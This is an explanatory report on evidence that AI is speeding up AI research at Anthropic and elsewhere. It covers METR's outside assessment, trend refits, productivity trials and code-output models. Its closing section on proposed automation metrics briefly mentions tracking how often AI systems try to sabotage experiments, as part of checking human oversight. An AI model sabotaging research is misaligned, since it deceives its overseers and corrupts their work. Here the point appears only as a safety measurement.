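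The August comparison measures the speed of research against what it would have been without AI, while the policy's main comparison is with past progress. The two can give different results when other sources of progress weaken. In September, Anthropic wrote that AI had helped maintain its rate of progress, with no clear sign of a dramatic acceleration. This is close to the case that its July revision excluded from the threshold.

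Anthropic also warned that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. Outsiders face a longer delay because the company redacted many of the indicators from the public Risk Report.

The public AECI series has a similar gap because it seems to follow the best models that Anthropic released, which may no longer have been the best it had built. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August Risk Report described Model 2, an internal system that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. The September system card mentions Model 2 and another unreleased system, Model 1, but names Opus 5 as the previous frontier on the AECI.

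## METR's outside reviews of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's public scores up to September 2026 showed no clear sign of a lasting bend in the trend. METR's 5 November assessment also used scores from newer, unreleased models and private records of the people, computing power and methods behind them.

### What METR could see

METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon limit it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, they had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

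Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, with sample tasks and answers. It also supplied staff surveys and records of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas of work, headcount, code output, and spending on AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics, except the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

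Outsiders lack most of these records when they try to separate AI from other causes of faster progress. METR could use them, but it relied on Anthropic's staff to gather and help interpret them. It worked most closely with the two researchers it believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration. These researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens.

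The main condition was that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

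The full version might not have settled the matter either. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### From 1.9 to "about twice as fast"

METR reported several figures for the acceleration, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in the AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
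| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same ratio under alternative choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The ratio when models from all developers are included |
| About 2 (possibly nearer 1.3 or 3) | METR's overall judgement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks |

The first three figures come from test scores. The last is a judgement that also takes in the redacted evidence, and its range covers values that would not surprise METR, so it isn't a confidence interval. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, attributes the judgement to most of the staff who worked on the project and mentions considerable disagreement among them.

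The new trend is about 29 index points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 puts the old one at about 15. Without the newest unreleased models, the ratio was 1.7, a figure Infobae traces to Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. At an old slope of 15, ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 differ by only three points a year, and the error in a single recent score can be larger than that, so the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is more informative than the 1.9.

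The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. METR tried different statistical techniques, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Almost every version still gave a ratio of around two, according to the 80,000 Hours article *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A ratio of 1.1, however, would mean almost no acceleration.

The 1.4 figure is harder to dismiss than one produced by an unusual choice of method, because it comes from adding data. METR offered two readings. In one, the baseline makes Anthropic's earlier progress look slower than it should, either because the early figures understate that progress or because the company was behind and later caught up. The ratio of 1.9 would then exaggerate the acceleration.

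In the other reading, Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. This could lower the ratio for the whole field even if the tuning never changed. If rivals held most of the earlier records with inflated scores and Anthropic holds the latest ones without inflation, the combined frontier would rise less than real ability did, and Anthropic's 1.9 could still be right.

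Public data allow a partial check of these readings. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli ran such a check expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced of it.

### Why METR credits AI

METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this figure substantially uncertain, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted.

The remaining argument works largely by ruling out other causes. METR had Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more training compute than before, but the old trend already included steady growth. This finding doesn't cover experiment compute.

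METR found other causes of the acceleration in late 2025 and thought they had probably played a large role then. 80,000 Hours says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The share METR attributes to AI therefore applies to October 2026, and AI's share a year earlier was probably much smaller.

The argument from persistence has a weakness, because a cause other than AI assistance can evidently last longer than a year. Reasoning models were the leading explanation for the bend in 2024, and the worldwide frontier has stayed close to its steeper slope for about two years since. To rule out another such cause at Anthropic, METR would need to know what the company changed in its training methods, and readers can't see that kind of detail.

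80,000 Hours cites the timing as evidence that AI coding help caused the acceleration, which seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But better research tools take time to produce better models. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that progress in pre-training takes three to six months to show up in a finished model. If so, coding help that became available in October would have affected scores mainly in 2026. The lack of a delay suggests that something else started the acceleration, which is also METR's view.

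The rest of the public evidence comes from interviews, in which several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The models still worked mainly as assistants, but researchers saw early signs of the models contributing independently in several parts of the training process.

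Researchers also cited factors other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers cannot tell what it was or how METR answered it.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72 times the old rate. Without AI, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI makes current progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

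| Overall acceleration | AI's effect if it caused 80% | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 2.1x | 1.5x |

These figures count only what AI has added since October 2025. Any help it gave before then is part of the old rate.

### The twelvefold polls

Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

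METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds the number less strange than it looks. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. She starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards:

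1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithmic efficiency has to supply the whole increase. It must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the total and about AI's share.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute gets no extra boost, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4x to 9x.
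3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the uplift has to be larger than it was at the start, perhaps about 10x.

Cotra says this fits the polls surprisingly well, though she calls her estimate very uncertain. Much of that uncertainty comes from the second step. If labour had a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the range would be about 3x to 5x, and with a weight of one-third it would be 8x to 27x. Working forwards from the polls gives an equally wide spread. Anthropic's April estimate that a 40x uplift would double the pace of progress implies that a 12x uplift speeds it up about 1.6x, while Todd's more generous figures imply 2.6x. If staff had overstated their gains by a factor of two, these speedups would fall to 1.4x and 2x.

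The polls are therefore compatible with METR's conclusion, but they would also have been compatible with much less or much more acceleration. They do make it harder to argue that AI assistance is too weak to matter, which seemed likely when the best outside estimate of uplift was 1.6x.

### A jump at Mythos

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the shape of METR's curve. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he objected that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Once the fit allows for such a jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

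For example, if the old slope was 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would put Anthropic's models 13.5 points above the old line after one year. If a jump supplied six of those points, the other 7.5, gained steadily over the year, would require a slope only 1.5 times the old one. Both cases give the same scores at the end of the year but different forecasts for the next year.

dprkay tested several versions by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart.

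| Fit | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's fit, with no jump | 1.9 times the old slope |
| Jump at Mythos and a new slope from then on | 1.63 times |
| Jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
| Ord's objection, with a jump at Mythos | About 1.4 times |

The ten-week delay gives Anthropic's staff time to use Mythos in their research before it affects later models. None of the refits removes the bend, so a jump alone doesn't explain the scores. But the refits estimate a smaller bend than METR's central figure, and Ord's estimate is below the bottom of METR's 95% interval. That interval doesn't account for this disagreement, because it assumes that the correct curve has no jump.

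The models on the chart other than Mythos, mostly from the smaller Opus line, improved at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. This is puzzling because they can't keep that up for long without overtaking the larger models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained the newer Opus models partly on outputs from Mythos, which would mean that some of their recent progress was catching up to Mythos.

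dprkay points out that METR's finding about training compute may not rule out Ord's explanation. Suppose a company's trend is for its largest training run to grow fivefold each year. It releases several models of the same size over one year and then one that is five times larger. The large model is on the trend, so the company can truthfully report that compute has not started to grow faster, but the company's scores would still jump when that model arrived. METR's finding rules out faster compute growth as the cause of the steeper slope, but an irregular release schedule could still distort a slope estimated from about a dozen models.

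AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also reported that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that METR relied too much on one curve, but outsiders can't check it. On the public scores alone, an acceleration of 1.4x to 1.7x is about as easy to defend as 1.9x.

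dprkay ends up closer to METR than the refits might suggest. In this account, Anthropic's progress has only recently reached twice its old rate and was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. A single straight line would hide such a change, since six months at 1.5 followed by six months at 2.3 also averages 1.9. METR itself saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and named this as a reason its estimate might be too low.

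### A slow baseline, or a late one

METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, since a low earlier rate raises the ratio. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% faster than the measured baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a reason for the slow baseline. The 2024 speedup in the worldwide frontier came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up that year but did in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. In this account, each company has sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year or more later.

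This fits several facts that are hard to explain by AI assistance alone. It explains why the public frontier showed no second doubling. It would also help explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when other developers are included, because a baseline that includes OpenAI already contains the 2024 acceleration. METR also agrees that something other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The size of the bend in public data is less certain than nostalgebraist implies. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1 on the ECI gives a slope ratio of only about 1.3. More importantly, METR saw records of Anthropic's reinforcement learning and its training compute in each area, so it could have noticed if the company had simply scaled up a method that OpenAI already used. METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders have no comparable evidence against nostalgebraist's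 explanation, and the redacted non-AI factor could be the one nostalgebraist proposes or something else.

Both explanations could be true. Reinforcement learning might have steepened the curve in late 2025, and AI assistance might have kept it steep as those gains began to fade, which is roughly METR's account. If so, the slope ratio compares a period before either cause with a period that contains both, and no analysis of the scores can show how much each contributed.

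### Only well-specified tasks

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. It has further doubts about what the acceleration implies for broader, vaguer work.

Naam argues this most forcefully. He finds that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that models completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecast from benchmarks. His findings are weak evidence about Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data. If messy work there followed the same pattern, METR's doubling could be correct for tests while the company's models became useful at a much steadier rate.

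Scores can also lag behind ability. METR noted that scores on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much, even as AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One reason METR gives for why it might have underestimated the acceleration is that the index misses some such real-world gains. There are errors in both directions, and nobody has shown which is larger.

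### The defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to the complaint about missing evidence on the day METR published. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had decided not to reveal exactly what drives the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing it.

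The second reason is somewhat persuasive. If a particular use of AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, describing it would help every rival do the same. This concern applies less obviously to evidence about the total effect, such as a measure of overall efficiency with the methods left out, although rivals can learn even from a bare number that an approach works.

The report's audience included investors as well as rival developers. Anthropic was about to go public in what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and both the pace of its research and any breach of its own safety limits matter to investors. This commercial interest doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything improperly. METR reached an unwelcome conclusion on the safety threshold and was free to publish it, and McCandlish stressed that METR's researchers had complete independence. But Anthropic, which had the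 most at stake, chose what everyone else could see. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, proposed that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

Alternatively, a second group could examine the same material without any methods being made public. If it independently attributed a similar share to AI, the public would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

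### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In an earlier review in May 2026, METR examined the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence presented for it inadequate.

METR's sharpest criticism was of a staff survey. METR found that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, which can visibly change the result of a small survey. METR asked for more respondents, more finely graded answers, better framing, and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

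METR also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research well before that point. The November assessment found such a case, with people still in charge and most of the gain coming from AI assistance.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important area of research. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

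The public and private versions of the August Risk Report left different impressions. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

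METR used figures from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was true of the central estimate, but no measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's safety policy attaches serious consequences to whether acceleration is above or below two. The 1.97 is a separate estimate from the 1.9 for the slope of the AECI. It is somewhat reassuring that they are close, though both depend on Anthropic's internal data.

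METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to warn before the risk becomes high.

Cotra went further after reading the November assessment. She thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, because progress had roughly doubled and AI was plausibly the main reason. But a slope ratio of 1.4 or 1.6 would fall short of the required doubling, so the dispute about the jump at Mythos matters for whether the observed rate meets the test.

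Anthropic's own position changed within days. In a filing for its share sale in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that a later filing declared the threshold crossed, based on the current pace and what Anthropic expects from its next models. The company was still evaluating the implications. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its rate of progress and new safety and security measures.

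## Experiments, surveys and work records on AI's help to researchers

METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, largely by ruling out other causes with evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Studies can also measure AI's help more directly by timing people's work with and without it, asking them how much it helps, or examining records of what they produce.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

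METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the mature open-source projects they worked on. The developers chose 246 real tasks from these projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, so the developers couldn't save it for the tasks where it would help most. When they could use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

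The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This early result comes from models released well before the acceleration at Anthropic. The developers had only moderate experience with AI tools, and they knew their projects so well that AI could help them less. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and high quality standards. The 19% slowdown is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects researchers at Anthropic in 2026.

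The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and this error is more relevant today because surveys are still a main source of evidence. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor when they reported a 4x uplift, the true figure would be about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether people who use AI agents all day misjudge their speed by as much.

### Why METR couldn't repeat it

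METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

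Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data don't establish a speed-up. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

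Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI can cut 20 of those hours to two but doesn't help with the rest. This would reduce the total by 18%. If the developer submits only the other 80 hours of work, the trial will find no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

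A reanalysis of the data somewhat supports METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently tell where AI would help, so the tasks they held back were probably ones with larger gains. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, which is a stronger claim than the intervals in the table justify.

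METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working about 3x as fast but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher spends ten minutes on a chart that would have taken a day by hand, the speed-up is very large, but the chart may be worth only ten minutes of the researcher's time.

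### Anthropic's code and automation figures

Work records don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to join a trial. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day was steady from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code, and rose faster in 2026, reaching 8 times its 2021–2024 level by the second quarter. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

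Some of this code is extra work that takes little effort with AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they didn't save the company four years of labour.

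Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. They are better evidence that Claude's judgement improved between models, though a Claude judge could favour suggestions that resemble its own.

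In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even a precise figure for the share of work that AI leads wouldn't tell us the speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of the existing work without taking up any human time, and everything else stayed the same, people would get through the existing work 1.35 times as fast. If the 26% were all extra projects, they would get through the existing work no faster. AI probably also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, and the index doesn't count that help.

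### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from the code figure. Kwa (2026) assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. In the simplest version:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code output, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is researcher uplift, or how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything to match AI's effect. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is 2.8, assuming AI gives no help outside coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, U would be 3.2.

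The result might seem to depend on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If researchers already have all the code they can use, more of it is worth little. Kwa therefore lets the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, vary. If g is the speed-up per hour of coding, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

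M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We know M but not g, so each value of σ gives one solution.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write 8 times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their time for other things. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up would be enough, because they would spend most of their time coding. The uplifts are so close partly by coincidence, since the effect of σ almost cancels out when M, the multiple of code written, is near e², or about 7.4.

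The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3x if they used to spend 70%.

Kwa mainly worries that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI also writes longer code. In METR's first trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves 4.4x as much code, which lowers the estimated researcher uplift to about 2x.

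Kwa replies that code output per person had risen 2.5x by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then went from 5.8x to 8x in the first half of 2026. Newer models don't seem to write much wordier code, so longer code can't explain most of the later growth. This reply is less convincing against the objection that much of the code has little value, because as code gets easier to produce, people have more reason to write things they barely need.

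Kwa's colleague Nate Rush raised both objections in a comment on a draft. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7x, which gives an uplift of only 1.6x. Other commenters argued that much of Anthropic's new code is for products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research. One commenter, who builds software with agents, said that finding good ideas was now the bottleneck and that agents only made them easier to test. Another questioned whether people divide their time as efficiently as the model assumes, especially when a company publicises how much code they write.

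Kwa settles on a researcher uplift of about 2.5x. To convert uplift into faster progress, he cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion of raising the uplift to the power 0.55, because research also needs compute. Kwa's 2.5x would then make progress 1.7 times as fast, and Rush's 1.6x would make it 1.3 times as fast. Code output alone is therefore good evidence that AI helped noticeably by mid-2026, but it can't show whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace.

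Code output can also be measured by how long a person would have taken to write it, rather than by the number of lines. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate this time for 7,524 code changes, using descriptions and samples of the code, and took the median of their estimates. This corrects for long-winded code but not for work of little value. Anthropic's 800 fixes would still count as four years of work by this measure.

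### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about whether its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It uses an AI classifier to judge each attempt and estimate how long a person would have needed. In November, it reported that its estimate of how often agents succeed on their own had at least doubled since the spring.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
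|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them. They succeeded on 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. The lowest rate was 25%, for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

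Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to avoid requests likely to fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model, but if they delegated harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' progress.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses this data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, models could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating METR's time horizons with capability scores predicts tasks of 6 to 9 hours.

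Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers on its tasks, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's and Google's researchers are experts in their own work, so this could account for most of a 33-fold or 41-fold gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. Naam accepts the point but argues that a factor of three or four remains.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose slowly between June and October. But the growth rate depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's time-horizon formula to the two rows of OpenAI's table gives a rough length for tasks completed 50% of the time of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. Extending the same curves to 80% gives 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, an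 increase of only about 30%.

This calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at longer tasks but still fail at many short ones. Naam's figures are good evidence that agents remain unreliable, but weaker evidence that AI's usefulness to researchers has grown slowly, because people can make good use of an agent that fails often.

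### How unreliable agents can still save time

An agent can save a researcher a lot of time even if it doesn't finish most tasks alone. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and the researcher spends ten minutes writing the request and checking the result. The table shows the average speed-up for different amounts of time spent checking and dealing with a failure.

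| Time to request and check | Time to deal with a failure | Speed-up at 23% success | Speed-up at 46% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 hours (start again by hand) | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 10 minutes | 45 minutes (correct the agent) | 4.0x | 5.2x |
| 90 minutes | 3 hours (start again by hand) | 0.8x | 1.0x |

Whether a person can rescue a failed attempt matters more here than the success rate. The last row also shows how AI can slow people down, as it did in METR's first trial. Rescues appear to be common. In OpenAI's records from the first half of 2026, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

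Low autonomy is therefore compatible with a large speed-up. In an earlier essay, *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam similarly distinguishes productivity gains for human researchers from increasingly autonomous self-improvement, and accepts that AI already provides the productivity gains.

OpenAI's staff act as if agents save them time. By October, the average researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's daily use would have cost about $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices. These figures measure use of agents rather than research results, so time an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as time spent on a successful one.

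OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. With Greenblatt's weights, the staff answer implies a 1.3x speedup in progress and the compute answer implies 1.2x. The choices were hypothetical, and people may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, but their answers imply a much smaller gain than the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

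People at OpenAI still supplied most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, researchers credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

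### From one person's speed to a company's

Even an accurate measure of one person's speed-up overstates the effect on a company. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent coding and half spent planning, waiting for results and deciding what they mean. If AI makes the coding 10 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, an engineer who only writes code could accurately report a 10x gain. But the project would still take 55 days, 5 for coding and 50 for the other work, which is only about 1.8 times as fast as before.

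In Kwa's simple model, the same 10x speed-up in coding produces an uplift of 3.2x, because researchers can change the project and substitute code for other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The 1.8x figure assumes a fixed mix of work. If the mix were fixed at Anthropic too, code output could at most have doubled, even if coding took no time, because coders would run out of useful things to write. The eightfold rise in code output therefore means either that researchers have changed how they work or that much of the new code contributes little to research.

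The bottleneck can also move to a different person. Anthropic expects human review to hold back development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. At OpenAI, one such bottleneck has eased, as researchers now post fewer questions in an internal help channel and one team has stopped holding support sessions for colleagues. Experiments per researcher have also risen there, reaching a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot as well, so the increase could come from AI, extra chips, or both.

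### Metrics that could separate AI from human effort

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking research automation. Several deal with whether people can still oversee AI's work, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Others would help identify the cause of faster progress.

| Proposed metric | How it would help |
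|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Shows whether methods are improving faster |
| Headcount and distribution of researchers' performance | Shows whether the company has more or better researchers |
| Distribution of compute | Separates compute for experiments from compute for running AI agents |
| Researchers' use of time | Shows which work AI has taken over and where people now spend their effort |
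| Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | Measures AI's effect while holding the task fixed |

If compute efficiency began to improve faster while staff and experiment compute stayed on their old trends, AI would become a more likely cause, especially if the company had also shifted compute to running agents. None of these metrics would be enough by itself. Chan and colleagues treat a falling headcount as a sign of automation, for example, but a company whose researchers had become more productive might hire more of them. They also suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute. That share would rise with automation, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for experiments.

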